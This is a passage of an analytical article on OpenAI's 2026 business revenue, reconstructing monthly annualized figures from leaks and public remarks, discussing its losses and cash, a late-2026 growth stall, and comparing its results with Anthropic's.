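Anthropic introduced products for two of the three industries before Friar's talk: Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 and Claude for Life Sciences that October. Both connect its general models to sources that professionals already use, such as the financial database FactSet and the laboratory software Benchling. Anthropic's customer stories have the same weakness as OpenAI's. For example, the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund estimated that Claude had raised productivity by about 20%, or 213,000 hours a year.

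Smaller, cheaper systems can also compete on narrow tasks. The Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario developed ThinkRare, an algorithm that scans health records for children who may have an undiagnosed rare disease. Spichak reports that it has led to 21 diagnoses. ThinkRare finds children who have not yet seen a specialist, while the Boston team worked on cases that specialists had failed to solve, so the two totals don't show which system is better.

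OpenAI's interest in these industries makes sense after the summer's price cuts. Customers who buy only tokens can compare price lists and switch providers, while those who buy help with a difficult job compare the price with the value of the job. An agent that used 45 million cached input tokens, 5 million fresh ones and 500,000 output tokens to improve a circuit would cost about $48 at Sol's September prices. If it saved an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, the chip company could pay several hundred dollars and still save money.

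Some drug companies already tie part of what they pay for AI drug design to research results. In January 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's sister company for drug design, a combined $82.5 million up front and nearly $3 billion more if the research met its goals.

OpenAI can charge such prices only if it supplies something hard to replace. In Cadence's product, Cadence supplies that part. ChipStack builds what the company calls a "Mental Model" of the designer's intentions from specifications and manuals, which, according to All About Circuits, lets it use a general model such as GPT-5 for chip design. If Gemini becomes cheaper or better, Cadence can offer that instead, and OpenAI would again have to compete on token prices. With GPT-Synopsys, OpenAI and Synopsys would share the revenue from a product built around OpenAI's model. Chip companies would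 pay the higher price only if the model did the work better than the agents they can already buy.

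## Revenue disclosures and the 32% rise

OpenAI's enterprise revenue probably did grow 32% from June to July 2026, and it kept growing quickly through September. But July was the month OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and the growth did not last. Total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. OpenAI was also spending more than $2 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

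### What OpenAI disclosed, and how

Businesses' share of OpenAI's revenue has grown substantially in two years. In October 2024, Friar said about 75% of revenue came from paying consumers, Gulf News reported. By September 2026, she described a roughly even split between consumers and businesses. Some of the figures from between those dates come from public statements, and others from leaks or people who attended private meetings.

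| Date | Disclosure | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75% of revenue from consumers | Public statement |
| September 2025 | 70% consumer, 30% enterprise | Unclear |
| Start of 2026 | 60% consumer, 40% enterprise | Attendee's account of the August 14 meeting |
| April 8, 2026 | Enterprise above 40%, with parity expected by the end of the year | Public statement |
| July 29 | July had already exceeded the second quarter | Leaked partial transcript of a staff meeting |
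| August 14 | Enterprise ahead of consumer; about $40 billion annualized | Attendee's account of a shareholder meeting |
| August 19 | Annualized revenue up 35% so far in the third quarter | Leak from a staff meeting |
| September 8 | Roughly even split by mid-year; July growth of 32% for enterprise and 20% overall | Public remarks, reported by journalists |
| November 10 | $10 billion in the third quarter; enterprise revenue doubled | Interview with Friar; leaks from an investor call |

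The April statement is the best sourced of the 2026 figures on the split, because Dresser published it on OpenAI's website. None of these disclosures defines enterprise revenue. It presumably covers ChatGPT plans for companies and the tokens that developers buy, but a freelancer who pays for tokens could count as either a business or a consumer. If OpenAI changed its definition between disclosures, the percentages are not comparable.

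### Revenue or customers

The 32% is more likely to be growth in revenue, as Hu reported, than in the number of customers, as The Next Web's wording could suggest. Both reports pair it with the same 20% rise in revenue over the same month, so they almost certainly use the same figures. CNBC's account of the September talk, which 杨 relayed, also applies the 32% to the enterprise business in a sentence about revenue. A 32% rise in customers would also be hard to believe. Friar wrote in September that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products, so that growth rate in July would have meant gaining about 600,000 businesses in a month. The Next Web, or its source at the August shareholder meeting, probably shortened "revenue from business customers".

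### How much OpenAI was making in June and July

The obvious dollar figure to pair with the percentages is $40 billion. If that was July's annualized revenue, June's was $33.3 billion ($40 billion ÷ 1.2). But the shareholder meeting was in mid-August, so the $40 billion may be more recent than the 20% growth figure.

The August 19 leak helps to settle this. According to a headline on 杨's news site, Friar told staff that annualized revenue had already grown 35% in the third quarter. If it had reached $40 billion by then, it was about $29.6 billion at the end of June, and 20% growth took it to about $35.6 billion in July. OpenAI's quarterly results fit this version better:

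| | If $40 billion was July's level | If $40 billion was mid-August's level |
|---|---|---|
| June, annualized | $33.3 billion | $29.6 billion |
| July, annualized | $40 billion | $35.6 billion |
| April and May average, annualized, given second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion | $23.5 billion | $25.4 billion |
| Implied third-quarter revenue (actual: $10 billion) | About $11.2 billion | About $10.5 billion |

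The first version requires June revenue to have been 42% above the April and May average, before GPT-5.6 came out, and it overshoots third-quarter revenue by more than 10%. The second requires a June increase of only 17% and comes within 5% of the third-quarter total. It also agrees with a Financial Times report, relayed by 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧* (2026), that annualized revenue rose from $24 billion at the end of 2025 to about $40 billion in August, with most of the increase coming from GPT-5.6. If annualized revenue was $29.6 billion before the release, about two-thirds of the increase came afterwards.

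These estimates also explain Friar's July 29 remark. Quartz, citing CNBC, reported that she told staff that annualized recurring revenue in July "had already exceeded the total for the second quarter". July's revenue can't have exceeded the second quarter's, because that would mean OpenAI made more than $6.7 billion in a month, or $80 billion annualized. July's annualized revenue was certainly higher than $6.7 billion, but so was every other month's that year, so Friar would have had no reason to mention it.

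She was most likely comparing the annualized revenue OpenAI added in July with what it added in the whole second quarter. July's 20% growth added about $5.9 billion. *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) gives first-quarter revenue as $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion annualized. If the annualized figure was about $24 billion at the end of March, the second quarter added about $5.6 billion. That would be a striking comparison for a staff meeting, though it partly reflects slow growth in the second quarter.

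### What 32% implies for the rest of the business

If enterprise and total revenue grew by 32% and 20%, the growth of everything else depends on how much of June's revenue came from enterprise. Let *s* be that share and *g* the growth of the rest, which is mostly consumer subscriptions. Then

0.32*s* + *g*(1 − *s*) = 0.20, so *g* = (0.20 − 0.32*s*) ÷ (1 − *s*).

If enterprise made up a share *s* of revenue in June, its share in July was 1.32*s* ÷ 1.20 = 1.1*s*. If *s* was half, enterprise made up 55% of revenue in July, and the rest of the business grew by 0.04 ÷ 0.5 = 8%.

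| Enterprise share in June | Growth of the rest | Enterprise share in July | Share of July's added revenue that came from enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12.0% | 44.0% | 64% |
| 45% | 10.2% | 49.5% | 72% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 55.0% | 80% |
| 55% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 88% |
| 62.5% | 0% | 68.8% | 100% |

Friar's two percentages are therefore compatible for any plausible starting share. Even 8% is fast for a single month, since revenue growing at that rate would reach two and a half times its starting level in a year. That fits her remark that the consumer side was growing at a decent rate.

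By the same calculation, enterprise needed only about 45.5% of June's revenue to reach half in July. Friar's statements that enterprise was roughly level with consumer at mid-year and ahead by August 14 can both be true if enterprise overtook consumer in July or early August.

Her November figures suggest that enterprise was still somewhat behind in June. In an interview reported by 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), Friar said that enterprise revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third, that consumer revenue had grown 20%, and that each now made up half of the total. If they had been equal in the second quarter, enterprise would have ended up with 2 ÷ (2 + 1.2) = 62.5%. Working backward from total revenue of $6.7 billion and $10 billion, with *E* for enterprise revenue in the second quarter,

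2*E* + 1.2 × (6.7 − *E*) = 10, so *E* = $2.45 billion, or 37% of revenue.

That is too low to match Dresser's figure of more than 40% in April, but rounding could account for the difference. If "doubled" meant a 1.9-fold increase, enterprise's share would have been about 42% in the second quarter and 53% in the third. Its share in June was probably a little above the quarter's average. If it was about 45%, the rest of the business would have grown about 10% in July, and enterprise would have overtaken it around the end of that month. "Roughly even by mid-year" was a generous description, but OpenAI did reach parity months before its target.

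### One month's growth

If revenue grew 32% a month for a year, it would increase by a factor of 1.32¹² ≈ 28. Annualized enterprise revenue would rise from about $13 billion in June 2026 to more than $350 billion a year later, so it would be a mistake to read Friar's figure as a forecast of sustained growth at that rate.

July was also an unusually good month to pick. Friar told staff that GPT-5.6, ChatGPT Work and Codex were driving growth, but companies often spend more while testing a new model, and some then stop using it. July also compared well because total revenue had grown only 18% in the whole second quarter.

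OpenAI told Fortune that annualized enterprise revenue doubled during the third quarter, which implies that after July's 32% rise it grew by about 52% over August and September combined, or 23% a month. Friar attributed the quarter's growth to coding and cybersecurity products and to Dots, OpenAI's agent platform for businesses. She also said that sales to small and medium-sized businesses had grown faster than in any of the previous six quarters. Luna's contribution is unclear because its price cut may or may not have raised revenue.

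The growth then stopped. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. If enterprise revenue had started October at $25 billion and kept growing 32% a month, it alone would have reached nearly $44 billion by then.

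### What an annualized figure leaves out

OpenAI calculates its annualized revenue by adding its revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, rather than simply multiplying a month's sales by twelve, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation, so outsiders don't know how recent the data are.

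The period used to annualize revenue matters most for customers who pay by the token. Suppose a company spends $1 million in one week on agents that rewrite an old program, then stops. Multiplying that week's spending by 52 adds $52 million to annualized revenue, and multiplying the month's spending by 12 adds $12 million, though the company has paid OpenAI only $1 million.

The $10 billion in annualized revenue that OpenAI announced in June 2025 excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annual Recurring Revenue Leaps 82% Compared to Last Year*. If OpenAI still excludes them, annualized revenue could be lower than actual revenue in some periods and higher in others. This is one reason not to expect the reconstruction of June and July to match the quarterly totals exactly.

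Auditors do not check these figures the way they check annual accounts. Quartz reports audited revenue of $13.07 billion for 2025, very close to the roughly $13 billion Friar predicted at the Goldman Sachs conference that September, which supports her reliability on revenue. The same accounts show a net loss of $38.5 billion, which a listener could not have guessed from the revenue figure.

### Losses and cash

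Between July and September, OpenAI's quarterly revenue reached $10 billion for the first time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), this was nearly three times the figure a year earlier. OpenAI's losses also grew, but more slowly than its revenue.

The adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third. This margin is the profit or loss from running the business, leaving out certain expenses, as a percentage of revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports, from documents seen by the Wall Street Journal, that the adjusted loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. These figures imply adjusted costs of about $16.8 billion in the second quarter and $20.9 billion in the third. The loss grew because costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose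 by $3.3 billion.

That does not mean OpenAI lost money on each new customer, because much of its spending goes on research and training, which it would have to fund even if sales were flat. Friar did not give the gross margin on enterprise sales, which is gross profit as a share of revenue. An investor would want that figure because, as with Luna, a discount can raise revenue while lowering gross profit.

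Landymore puts the third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. This is probably before the adjustments companies commonly make to remove the cost of paying employees in shares.

OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites, and has about $130 billion on its balance sheet. At that rate the money would last almost three years. But *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also committed to spend about $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. Its current cash can't cover that, so it needs much higher revenue, more outside funding or easier terms from its suppliers.

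### The stall in October and November

The $50 billion at the end of November was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which must have been around $62 billion. The Wall Street Journal's sources blame the shortfall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. 박 reports that neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected.

Annualized revenue from advertising in ChatGPT had meanwhile grown to $3 billion, from almost $1 billion in mid-August. If OpenAI includes advertising in its total and part of that growth came after September, revenue from everything else was flat or slightly down. Price cuts may have contributed, since the GPT-6 models let customers do the same work for less money.

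OpenAI can still meet its 2026 revenue forecast, which 中财网's *OpenAI IPO前弃用户指标 全力以收入为北极星* (2026) reports as about $35 billion. Its revenue was $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and another quarter at $50 billion annualized would add $12.5 billion, for a total of $34.9 billion. The $105 billion forecast for 2027 is much harder to reach, since average monthly revenue would have to be more than double November's level.

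On December 3, the day the Journal published its report, Greg Brockman sent staff a memo that made "time-discounted revenue" the company's most important measure. Bloomberg obtained the memo, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, describes it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) explains that the measure converts expected future revenue into its value today:

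present value = revenue ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years.

At a discount rate of 20% a year, for example, $100 million in six months is worth about $91 million today, and $120 million in two years is worth about $83 million, so the project with the smaller but earlier revenue ranks higher. Brockman told staff that most projects should aim for about six months, although OpenAI would keep making long-term investments in areas such as drug development.

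He also told staff not to chase "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which need another step before they become revenue. The 25 million Codex users Friar mentioned in September are one such metric. Revenue is also a flawed target, since a team can raise it by selling at a loss. Brockman partly addressed this by saying that more efficient use of computing would free more of it to earn revenue.

### Comparison with Anthropic

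Anthropic is the obvious company to compare with OpenAI. Its figures are easier to trust because they come from the prospectus for its November stock-market listing, for which it is legally liable. Most of OpenAI's figures come from leaks, though Friar has confirmed its third-quarter revenue. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives Anthropic's results for both quarters.

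| | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 18% | Almost 50% | 144% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% | 19% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | −$10.1 billion | −$10.9 billion | About $2.2 billion | About $2.5 billion |

Anthropic's adjusted profits here are calculated by multiplying its margins by its revenue. Without the adjustments, it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts and cited $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. OpenAI may adjust its results differently, but no plausible difference in method would close a gap of more than $13 billion in a quarter.

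The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full value of sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 in revenue and $20 in costs, but OpenAI would record $80 in revenue.

Anthropic would still be ahead if it used OpenAI's method. If half of its sales went through partners that kept 20%, its third-quarter revenue would fall by a tenth, to about $15.3 billion. Partners would have to keep 41% of all its sales to bring its revenue down to OpenAI's $10 billion. The method has less effect on growth, as long as the share of sales through partners stays about the same, and the two companies grew at nearly the same rate in the third quarter.

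But Friar's claim was about enterprise revenue, where Anthropic's lead is larger. OpenAI made about $5 billion from businesses in the third quarter, while Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, made $17 billion in total. Friar said in November that Anthropic's success had shown her how much OpenAI could gain by selling through more cloud companies, which its contract with Microsoft had largely prevented. She expects those sales to become an important source of growth in 2027.

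Price competition also affects Anthropic. It told investors that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%. OpenAI has not published an equivalent figure showing how much the summer's price cuts reduced its own growth.
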